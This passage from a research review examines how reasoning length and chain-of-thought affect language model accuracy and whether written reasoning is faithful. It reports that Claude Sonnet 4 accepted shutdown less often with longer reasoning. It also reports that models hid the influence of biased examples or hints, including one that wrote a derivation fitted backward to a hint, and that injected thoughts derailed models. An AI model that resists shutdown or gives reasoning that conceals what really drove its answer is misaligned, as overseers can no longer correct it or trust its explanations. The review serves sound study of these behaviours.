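| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logic puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total of 45 | 11 | 11 | 21 | 0 |

Asking the models for more reasoning helped as often as it hurt, even on tasks the researchers had built to reveal harm. When the researchers sorted the models' own answers by length, the longer ones were never clearly better. The paper is not entirely consistent about these trends. For example, the main text describes a pronounced decline for R1 on the logic puzzles in the controlled setup, but the summary table lists the same trend as noisy.

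The cautioned prompt made little difference on the counting task. The Claude models still did worse with larger budgets when there were several distractors, although on the Python version Opus 4 lost less accuracy than it did when told to use every token.

Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 kept their accuracy with longer reasoning on four sets of school arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant facts added. Most of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks were similarly unaffected. But the traces on the arithmetic problems stayed below 1,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence about how very long reasoning would affect arithmetic. On questions about AI safety, most curves were flat or noisy, but the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60 percent with little reasoning to 47 percent with a lot.

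### Long traces as a symptom

The natural setup compares answers to the same question, so the downward slope can't arise merely because hard questions get longer traces. But it doesn't show why one attempt ran longer than another. If a model misreads a clue, it will run into contradictions, go back and try again, so the trace will be long because the attempt had already gone wrong.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model finds a good approach in 80 percent of its attempts, writes a short trace and is right 90 percent of the time. In the other 20 percent it gets lost, writes a long trace and is right 30 percent of the time. Additional tokens do no harm in either case. If researchers take five attempts per question and rank them by length, the expected accuracy is:

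| Rank by length | Shortest | Second | Third | Fourth | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90 | 90 | 87 | 74 | 50 |

When at least one of the five attempts at a question gets lost, the longest trace is always a lost one. This happens for 67 percent of questions. The curve falls by 40 points, but cutting the long traces short would not correct any of these answers.

The logic puzzles look like a case of this. All nine models did worse on their longer attempts, but none got clearly worse when prompted to reason more, and four improved. Gema and colleagues interpret this to mean that models explore without focus when they choose how long to reason, and that an explicit budget may restrain them. They found that the shortest traces worked through the clues in order, while the longest tried one hypothesis after another and cast doubt on earlier deductions. A confused model would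 also write that kind of trace, so the comparison fits both explanations.

The controlled setup is better evidence because the researchers chose the budget. But it measures the effect of an instruction, and telling a model to use every token may make it pad its answer or look for complications. The condition without thinking also uses a different prompt, which tells the model to answer directly. The Claude models' declines on the counting task are therefore good evidence that being told to think hard can hurt on a trivial question with distracting content. It is less clear how much of the decline comes from the number of tokens.

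Nobody appears to have repeated these tasks on models released in 2026. The closest replication, *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), applied the natural setup to models from 2025. Without distractors, longer traces were less accurate on a test of social bias and a set of hard reasoning problems, but more accurate on questions that combine several facts and on customer-service tasks with tools. The researchers then had a language model write, for each question, a long document that resembled the question but did not help answer it. With these documents in the prompt, longer traces were less accurate on every benchmark they examined.

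The documents alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over eleven datasets from 77.8 to 48.0. They also made traces longer, so confusion could again explain both the length and the errors. Longer traces were less accurate, but in a separate test on six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally lost less accuracy to distractors. The exception was the 14B and 32B models, which were almost identical.

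### Forcing a model to continue

A more direct test is to make a model continue reasoning when it is about to stop. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this with three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. The researchers blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait". They repeated this several times and recorded the accuracy after each extension.

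On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the model with 1.5 billion parameters first improved and then got much worse:

| Average thinking tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 385 (no intervention) | 82.2 |
| 1,100 | 87.3 |
| 15,980 | 70.3 |

Accuracy followed the same pattern for the other two models and on two harder sets of mathematics problems. Here the extra text must have caused the decline, because the researchers added it to traces that would otherwise have ended. The first extensions, however, raised accuracy by 5 points.

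Ghosal and colleagues call this early gain an illusion. In their explanation, more thinking makes the model's answers more varied, and some of the varied answers happen to be right. They illustrate this with a model whose answers follow a bell curve and a reward that is also a bell curve, centred on the best answer. Let d be the distance between the two centres and v the sum of the two variances. The expected reward is then

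reward = 1/√(2πv) × exp(−d²/(2v))

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives v = d². If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, more variation at first raises the reward by producing more answers close to the best one. Once v exceeds d², too many answers land far away and the reward falls. If the typical answer is already close, any additional variation lowers the reward.

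The measurements fit the second half of this account better than the first. On GSM8K, the entropy of the final answers, a measure of how varied they are, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. But each answer to a school mathematics problem is either right or wrong, and random variation would rarely produce the one correct number. A model that was right 82 percent of the time would also lose many correct answers by varying them. More likely, the first "Wait" led the model to find some real mistakes. The researchers measured entropy alongside accuracy but did not change it separately, so they can't show that it caused either the rise or the fall in accuracy.

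It is also unclear how far the result extends to ordinary use. A model that solves a school problem in 385 tokens has nothing useful to add when forced to write another 15,000. According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), models pushed past a certain length become unstable and start to repeat themselves. Ghosal and colleagues tested only models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and acknowledge the lack of larger ones as a gap. Their experiment shows that forced continuation can ruin correct answers in small models, but it doesn't show that models think too long when they decide for themselves when to stop.

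### Asking large models to be brief

Length may also matter for models that are not reasoning models, and may matter more for larger ones. Hakim proposed this to explain why small models did better than large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. On these problems, large models wrote longer responses, averaging 202 tokens compared with 127 for small models, but used slightly fewer reasoning steps.

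To test the idea, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three prompts. The control prompt was the original one, which didn't mention length or reasoning for most problems. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, it told the model to think carefully and answer only "Yes" or "No". The brief prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words, or for a letter and one sentence. The direct prompt asked for only the answer. The small models' scores with the brief and direct prompts can be calculated from the published gaps.

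| Prompt | Small models (%) | Large models (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4 | 40.2 | 44.2 |
| Brief | 81.3 | 66.5 | 14.8 |
| Direct | 69.5 | 61.7 | 7.8 |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points. Accuracy was lower with the direct prompt than with the brief one, by 11.8 points for the small models and 4.8 for the large ones, which suggests that a little reasoning was useful. Because the small models lost more, the gap between the two groups shrank further.

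Hakim takes this as proof that verbosity causes the large models' failures. The main weakness of this argument is that the problems were chosen because large models did badly on them with the control prompt, and scores selected for being low tend to rise on a second measurement (regression to the mean). Repeating the control prompt would reproduce the same answers, because Hakim always had the models pick the most probable next token. But any change in wording can alter the answers to questions that a model only just gets right or wrong.

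Chance alone could produce a result of this size in an extreme case. Imagine four large models that each have a 70 percent chance of solving any problem, independently of one another. On about 8 percent of the problems, at most one of the four will succeed, and their average accuracy on those problems will be 23 percent. If they try those problems again with a new prompt that has no real effect, their accuracy will return to 70 percent. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, so the rebound would be smaller but in the same direction. The small models were selected for high scores, so their scores should drop a little, and they fell by 3.1 points.

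Two additions to the design would help separate a real effect of brevity from regression to the mean. One is a placebo prompt that changes the wording but not the length. The other is to run the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems, or at least to select the problems with one group of large models and test them on another. Without either, the 26.3 points combine an effect of brevity with an unknown amount of regression.

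The brief prompt also changed more than length. For multiple-choice questions, it told the model to give a letter, whereas the control prompt ended with only "Answer:". The scoring program marked a response wrong if it found no answer in it. The largest gap under the control prompt, 71.4 points, appeared on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. That gap is suspiciously large for models of this size, and some of it may come from answers the program couldn't read. The direct prompt was also flawed, because large models still wrote a median of 57 tokens when told to give only the answer.

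The "large" group is also loosely defined. Hakim sets the threshold at 70 billion parameters, but the four large models in the intervention include one with 32 billion and one with 67 billion. The paper refers to 11 large models in the full study but lists only four at or above the threshold. Hakim acknowledges that the gap was wider for the four models in the intervention (44.2 points) than for the large models as a whole (28.4 points), and calls the reduction an upper bound.

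The brief prompt put the large models ahead of the small ones on two benchmarks, by 7.7 points on GSM8K (13 problems) and 15.9 points on science and technology questions from MMLU (11 problems). The gap did not shrink on BoolQ, where the control prompt already limited answers to a bare yes or no and the brief prompt also included a request for a reason. So the study gives some reason to try a shorter format when a large model does unexpectedly badly, but it doesn't establish that larger models fall behind because of verbosity.

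### Stopping at the first right answer

Another approach is to check whether the model had already reached the right answer partway through a trace. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split each trace at its line breaks. After each piece, they added a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly found the answer, then made the model give one. They call additional reasoning verbose if the answer stays right, and harmful if the model had the right answer at some point but ends with a wrong one.

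Most of their models answer questions about images, but the researchers also tested two language-only settings. The table shows accuracy in percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. For the last column, they stopped each trace at the first point where the model's answer was right.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopped at first right answer |
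|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 |

The last column counts a question as solved if the right answer appears at any point in the reasoning. Stopping at that point requires knowing the correct answer in advance, as Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge, and they describe the column as a measure of what perfect stopping could achieve. For Qwen3 on GPQA, the gain of 22.1 points is the share of questions on which the model was right at some point but wrong at the end.

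Some of those right answers will be lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed independently at ten points in a trace would hit the right one at least once on 94 percent of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and Qwen3's traces had about 125 pieces on average. Neighbouring pieces usually give the same answer, so the real effect of luck is far smaller. The researchers also found harmful reasoning more often on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones (24 percent against 11 percent of solved questions in their image tests). If guessing were the whole explanation, multiple-choice questions should have had the higher rate. But the two kinds of question came from different material and may also differ in difficulty.

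Other examples look like real losses. Asked what would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, one model first gave the correct answer, krill. It then explained that herring would increase, but chose herring anyway. Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify 4,842 cases like this from the image tests. Logical errors and misreadings of the image were the most common causes, and calculation errors were not the largest group for any model on any benchmark. An accumulation of arithmetic slips, as in the theory of an optimal reasoning length, is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in these tests.

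The researchers also report that accuracy falls to about 20 percent once a model has continued for 100 pieces past its first right answer. This figure has the same weakness as the natural setup, because a model with high confidence in its answer usually stops well before then. Most traces this long therefore come from cases where the model's confidence was low.

### Stopping without knowing the answer

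A rule for practical use has to decide when to stop without access to the correct answer, and it will sometimes stop a model that was about to correct itself. Let a be the accuracy if every trace stopped at a given point, h the chance that continuing turns a right answer into a wrong one, and r the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a right one. Continuing then changes accuracy by

(1 − a)r − ah

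Suppose 60% of traces have the right answer at a given point (a = 0.6), and continuing would spoil 10% of those (h = 0.1) and correct 20% of the rest (r = 0.2). Continuing every trace gains 8 points of accuracy and loses 6, so it is worth doing. Perfect stopping would keep all of the gains and avoid the losses. Stopping every trace at that point would avoid the losses but also give up the gains. To do better than always continuing or always stopping, a rule needs some sign that distinguishes the traces continuing would correct from those it would spoil.

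Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that stops a reasoning trace once the answer has stayed the same for a set number of consecutive pieces. The results are averages over the image tests.

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Average length (pieces) | Right at some point, wrong at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| Stop after 5 unchanged answers | 64.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
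| Stop after 2 unchanged answers | 63.2 | 5.1 | 14.1 |

The rule shortened the text by half to two thirds but recovered none of the lost accuracy. It even increased the share of questions on which the model reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one. Models evidently return to a right answer fairly often after leaving it, and the rule sometimes stopped them before they did.

A model trained to decide for itself how much to reason used less computation than one trained to reflect, but was no more accurate. DualMind-VLM, which was built to choose between quick and slow answers, scored 66.3 percent with traces of 11.2 pieces, while VL-Rethinker, whose training encourages reflection, scored 66.6 percent with 23.4. The two models also differ in other ways, and DualMind-VLM still lost right answers on 8.6 percent of questions.

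Hakim recommends routing each problem to a suitable model or prompt, but did not test a router on new problems. A router would have to identify the 7.7 percent of problems where brevity might help before seeing any answers. The classifier that decided when to apply CoT to instruction-following tasks is better evidence that routing can work, although it recovered only part of the loss.

Dividing the same computation among several short attempts has given clearer gains. Ghosal and colleagues split 16,000 tokens among independent traces and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, this raised their smallest model's score by about 10 points over ordinary reasoning, whereas extending a single trace to the same total lowered it by about 12. Voting works when right answers agree with one another more than wrong ones do, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as it might with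 a strong distractor. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating longer traces and repeated attempts as interchangeable uses of one "budget", because they need different resources and fail in different ways.

If longer attempts at the same question are more often wrong, a voting system can give them less weight after they have finished, even if length does not cause the errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* describes a voting method that uses reasoning length in this way. Cutting off a trace, however, helps only if the remaining text would have done harm. Comparing lengths across different questions is even less reliable. Hu and colleagues report in their survey that length often reflects how close a problem is to the training data, and that models sometimes reason less on the hardest problems even when they have budget left.

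The clearest test would be to stop a random half of a set of partial traces and let the others continue. Researchers could then estimate h and r at each point for each kind of task, and check whether anything visible in the trace predicts which way an answer will change. Caldarella and colleagues' method already produces an answer at every point, so most of the necessary data exist.

When distraction is the problem, changing what the model attends to may work better than changing how long it reasons. Giving the model examples of real students corrected its grade predictions at almost every reasoning length. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with an additional reward for identifying the useful information in a noisy prompt. Its average score with misleading documents rose from 24.6 to 33.4, compared with 31.5 when they rewarded only correct answers and 25.0 when they only changed the prompt.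 *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that extra computation in general helps when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to judge between them.

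## Tests of whether the written reasoning decides the answer

When CoT prompting raises a score, the gain can have at least three sources. The content of the steps may lead the model to the answer, the format of the demonstrations may make the task clearer, or the extra tokens may give the model more room to compute. Researchers tell these apart by changing one of them and checking whether the answers change. Many of these experiments also test whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer.

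### Altered demonstrations

In an early experiment, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022, *Text and Patterns*) divided each worked example in the prompt into symbols (such as numbers, names or dates), patterns (such as equations) and the remaining text. They altered one part at a time and tested PaLM 62B on four tasks: solving GSM8K school maths problems, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, working out dates, and sorting numbers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

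| Demonstrations | GSM8K | Sport | Dates | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1 | 71.1 | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| Ordinary CoT | 27.4 | 93.7 | 45.2 | 60.6 |
| Symbols replaced by placeholders | 25.7 | 92.1 | 37.4 | 61.8 |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 64.8 |
| Patterns removed | 21.5 | 79.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| Patterns without text | 10.0 | 74.1 | 33.5 | – |

False equations such as 5 + 3 = 7 in the prompt's worked examples lower the model's accuracy on GSM8K only slightly. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that the worked steps mainly show the model what kind of output to produce and do less to teach it how to solve the task. The steps the model writes for itself may still matter, because an example with a false sum can still prompt the model to write an equation for the new question, and the model may then get that sum right.

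On the sport task, by contrast, accuracy fell below chance when the demonstrations named the wrong sport. A sentence in this task is plausible if the athlete's sport matches the activity, and the model has to learn this rule from the demonstrations. The rationales that Wei and colleagues wrote for the prize tasks are closer to this case because they also explain what the task requires, so a false rationale would probably have done more harm there than on GSM8K.

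The paper's summary also goes further than some of its figures support. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh describe results without patterns as similar to direct answering, but on GSM8K, the model without the equations kept about two thirds of its gain over direct answering.

### Shortened traces and inserted mistakes

Researchers have to change a model's written reasoning to find out whether the model uses it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

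One problem says that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and got 7.2 percent. When an inserted mistake changed 24 to 20 in its written reasoning, the model's answer changed too. It calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

The table shows how much the answers depended on the trace. For the truncation score, the researchers plotted how often the model gave the same answer with a shortened trace as with the full one, and measured the area above that curve. A score of 0 means shortening the trace never changed the answer. The mistake score is calculated the same way.

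| Benchmark | Truncation score | Mistake score | Change in accuracy with CoT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
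| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

On AQuA, the written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time. On the last three benchmarks it did so less than 10 percent of the time, so most of that reasoning was post hoc, meaning the model would have given the same answer without it.

A model's answers can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy or lowers it. LogiQA had the second-highest scores in both tests of dependence but gained only one point of accuracy from the reasoning. HellaSwag lost accuracy, although its answers depended on the reasoning about as much as MMLU's.

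Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the traces without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the benefit did not depend on information hidden in the exact wording.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that removing or altering a step in a reasoning trace may produce text the model would never have written. If the answer then changes, the cause could be the unfamiliar text rather than the loss of that step.

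### Filler in place of reasoning

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning traces with rows of dots, up to the length of the original traces. Accuracy did not rise on any benchmark and fell slightly on some. The first chain-of-thought experiments had also tested dots, with similar results. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler such as dots could match chain of thought on certain tasks, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks.

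Some newer models do gain from filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, with no written reasoning. The table shows percent accuracy on each task with the filler they report for it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
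| Add a number to a remembered fact | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Add two remembered facts | 21 | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Find a letter in a remembered name | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31 | 61 | 18 | 36 |

In a simplified version of the last task, x is 51, y is 2x − 21, and the model must give 3y − 79. The researchers could read intermediate values such as y from the model's internal activity at the filler positions. They also showed that the model was using what it had computed there. When they copied the stored activity at those positions from one problem into another, DeepSeek V3's answer changed in 35 percent of pairs, and in 6 percent it gave the other problem's answer.

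This fits the theoretical result that filler cannot replace a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but they were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler seems to give the model more room for a calculation short enough to fit in one pass.

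Filler does not always help. Qwen 3 480B gained 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition, and filler placed before the question did not help. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 points on MMLU and ARC, mostly larger for smaller models. Extra tokens alone can therefore change the slope of a scaling curve, and a filler test on one model is weak evidence about another. Wei and colleagues ran no such test on the prize tasks, but null results from other models of that period suggest that extra tokens alone would have done little for PaLM.

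### Dependence on the trace and model size

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters on a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without CoT. CoT changed the 13B model's answers more often than the 175B model's on seven of the eight benchmarks. On addition problems, it changed the largest models' answers least, and it changed all models' answers less on easier problems. The researchers described this as inverse scaling of faithfulness.

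Part of the trend has a simpler explanation, which is that a larger model can answer more questions correctly without written steps, so its answer is less likely to change. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the trace, since the model may have reached the same result in two ways.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three open model families and found similar trends under some conditions. They also noticed that weak models often pick the same letter whatever the question, which makes their answers look unaffected by CoT. To correct for this, they shuffled the options and measured how often the direct answer kept its letter:

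corrected score = share of answers unchanged by CoT / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

Two hypothetical models whose answers never change with CoT can get different corrected scores. One always picks A, so shuffling the options never changes its letter, and it scores 1/1 = 1. The other always knows the right answer among four options, so its letter stays the same only a quarter of the time, and it scores 1/0.25 = 4. The second model therefore counts as much less faithful, although we know only that it is more accurate. Across the real models, accuracy explained 74 percent of the variation in the corrected score, and Bentham and colleagues doubted that the score was a valid measure of faithfulness.

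Their results do not support a general turning point at 13 billion parameters either. In Llama 2, answers already changed less with each increase in size from 7B upwards, and in the Pythia family the turning point was about 1B.

Later evidence on model size is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) used another model to judge the faithfulness of 12 reasoning models and found almost no relation between faithfulness and the number of parameters active for each token. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent, so training probably matters more than size. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models depended less on the end of a trace and more on its earlier steps, which could mean that they had reached the answer sooner or that they had memorised it.

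### Examples that point to the wrong answer

The experiments described so far start with an ordinary prompt. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added a misleading influence to the prompt and checked whether models mentioned it in their written reasoning. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes one such prompt, which contained solved multiple-choice questions whose answer was always "A". On a new question, models then wrote reasoning that justified A. Barez and colleagues report that biases of this kind lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percent, and that the models never mentioned the order of the options in their reasoning.

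Chua and colleagues give an example of a biased prompt changing a model's reasoning. GPT-3.5 wrote that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants when the prompt was unbiased, but that oil breaks down and increases them when the prompt favoured the opposite answer. Each argument sounds reasonable by itself, so a reader who saw only the second would see no sign of the bias.

Hindsight Neglect also opens with misleading examples, yet CoT raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on it. One difference is that the written calculation determines the answer, so the model would have to contradict its own text to approve of the bet. A question about oil spills can be argued either way, and an argument about nutrients doesn't draw attention to the position of the answer.

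The demonstrations also differed. PaLM saw a rationale that judged a bet by its expected value. Chua and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a version of Hindsight Neglect whose examples had answers but no rationales, and asked it to reason step by step. The share of answers that followed the bet's outcome was still 34 percentage points higher with the misleading examples. The models and prompts differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that PaLM needed to see the right criterion as well as write out its reasoning.

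A written calculation does not guarantee that the model reached its answer that way. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value to fit.

Reasoning models mention such hints more often than ordinary models do, but not reliably, and the rate varies considerably between tests. In one test that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint 39 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent. In another, DeepSeek-R1 did so 59 percent of the time and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 only 7 percent.

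Training can reduce the bias. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on prompts with a suggested answer, paired with reasoning the model had written without seeing the suggestion. The effect of suggested answers fell from 23 to 3 points on new tasks. The effect of the examples in Hindsight Neglect, which were not part of the training, fell only from 34 to 25 points.

### Which steps change the outcome

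A newer method leaves the prompt and the trace as they are. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model after each step, let it continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as before. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is the change in that probability:

advantage = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from before it)

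They call a step consequential if they are at least 95 percent sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and the probability did not change. Later it questioned the coordinates of a particular point and found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 percent. The two sentences look very similar, and language models that read the traces were poor at identifying the consequential steps.

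Du and colleagues then combined this method with a misleading cue. They gave Qwen3-1.7B descriptions of 100 personal conflicts in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. With the cue, the share of responses that agreed with its answer rose from 37 to 95 percent, and the share containing at least one consequential step fell from 58 to 15 percent. The cue had usually determined the answer before the model began to reason, even when the trace mentioned the cue.

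This evidence comes from one small model on one kind of question. A low advantage also doesn't mean that a step is useless. If a model always calculates the expected value correctly in Hindsight Neglect, continuing from before that step gives the same answer as continuing after it, so the advantage is zero even though the answer may depend on the written number. The method shows when the outcome stops being uncertain, so it can't detect a step that is necessary but predictable.

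Du and colleagues found that bigger models and thinking mode mainly increased the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved the problem before it began to write. This claim, one of the paper's larger ones, has the same flaw, because the probability of a correct ending at the first step includes the effect of all the reasoning still to come. A model that reliably solves a problem by writing out its reasoning would have a high probability from the start, even if it could never answer correctly without that reasoning.

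### Recovery from injected thoughts

A model that relies on its written reasoning also has to detect when that reasoning is wrong. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this by starting a model's reasoning with text from elsewhere and letting the model continue. The inserted text was either rambling with no useful content, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, or an attempt at the right question that contained mistakes. The main tests used versions of DeepSeek R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, science and coding.

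The larger models were almost always right when researchers asked them whether an unrelated thought addressed the question. But when the same kind of thought appeared at the start of the models' own reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply. In the worst case, a model lost 92 percent of its original accuracy.

The effect of model size depended on how much of an unrelated thought the researchers injected. With the first tenth, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, even though accuracy without any injection rose with size. The trend was weaker with a third or two thirds of the thought and disappeared with all of it. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for short thoughts in two other model families, so larger models were worse at returning to the question on this test.

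The researchers read 30 of the 70B model's failures and 30 of its successes. In 28 of the failures, the model continued in the style of the unrelated thought. It often checked its work, but only on the wrong problem. In 16 of the successes, it detected that it was solving the wrong question, and in another nine it returned to the right one only after its reasoning had ended. The other five were correct by chance.

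Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the injected text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for mistaken thoughts and for complete thoughts about an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

This can be consistent with the finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models depend less on their reasoning. They mostly tested whether a model needed its own reasoning on questions it could often answer directly, while Yang and colleagues replaced the start of the reasoning with text the model had not written. A model may not need its reasoning for an easy question and still be misled by a bad start. The multilingual experiments found that larger models are more sensitive to early steps, which would also make them easier to mislead in this way.

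### Why an unfaithful trace can accompany a real gain

These experiments answer different questions, so a model can pass one test and fail another.

| Intervention | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altered demonstration | What the model needs from the example | Whether it uses the steps it writes itself |
| Shortened trace or inserted mistake | Whether the answer depends on that text | Whether the trace omits other influences |
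| Filler | Whether extra tokens alone raise accuracy | Whether the model also uses written content |
| Misleading example or hint | Whether the trace omits a known influence | Whether reasoning helps on ordinary questions |
| Continuing many times from each step | When the outcome becomes settled | Whether a predictable step is necessary |
| Injected thought | Whether foreign text can take over the reasoning | How often the model goes astray by itself |

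Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, they must include every important influence, and the reasoning must be sound. Traces that omit influences or contain errors can still raise accuracy, as long as they correct more answers than they spoil. In one of their examples, a model gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without noting the correction and gets the perimeter right.

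The gain can also come from a minority of questions. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without CoT. With CoT, it gives the same answers to those 60, corrects 15 others by calculation, and repeats its wrong answers to the remaining 25. Accuracy rises from 60 to 75 percent, although 85 answers stay the same. By the measure that Lanham and colleagues used to compare model sizes, most of the reasoning would count as post hoc, even though CoT raised accuracy.

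In contrast, when GPT-4o rejected a string, saying that it did not have seven letters, its answer apparently followed from its stated reason, which was wrong.

None of these experiments examined the traces that PaLM wrote for the prize tasks, so the source of its gains is still partly a guess. Hindsight Neglect would be a good task to test because its main step produces a single number. Researchers could change −46.70 to +46.70 in the trace just before the model gives its answer. If the model then approved of the bet, the written value would have decided its answer. If it still rejected the bet, it would have either recalculated the value internally or learned from the demonstration to reject such bets without using the value.
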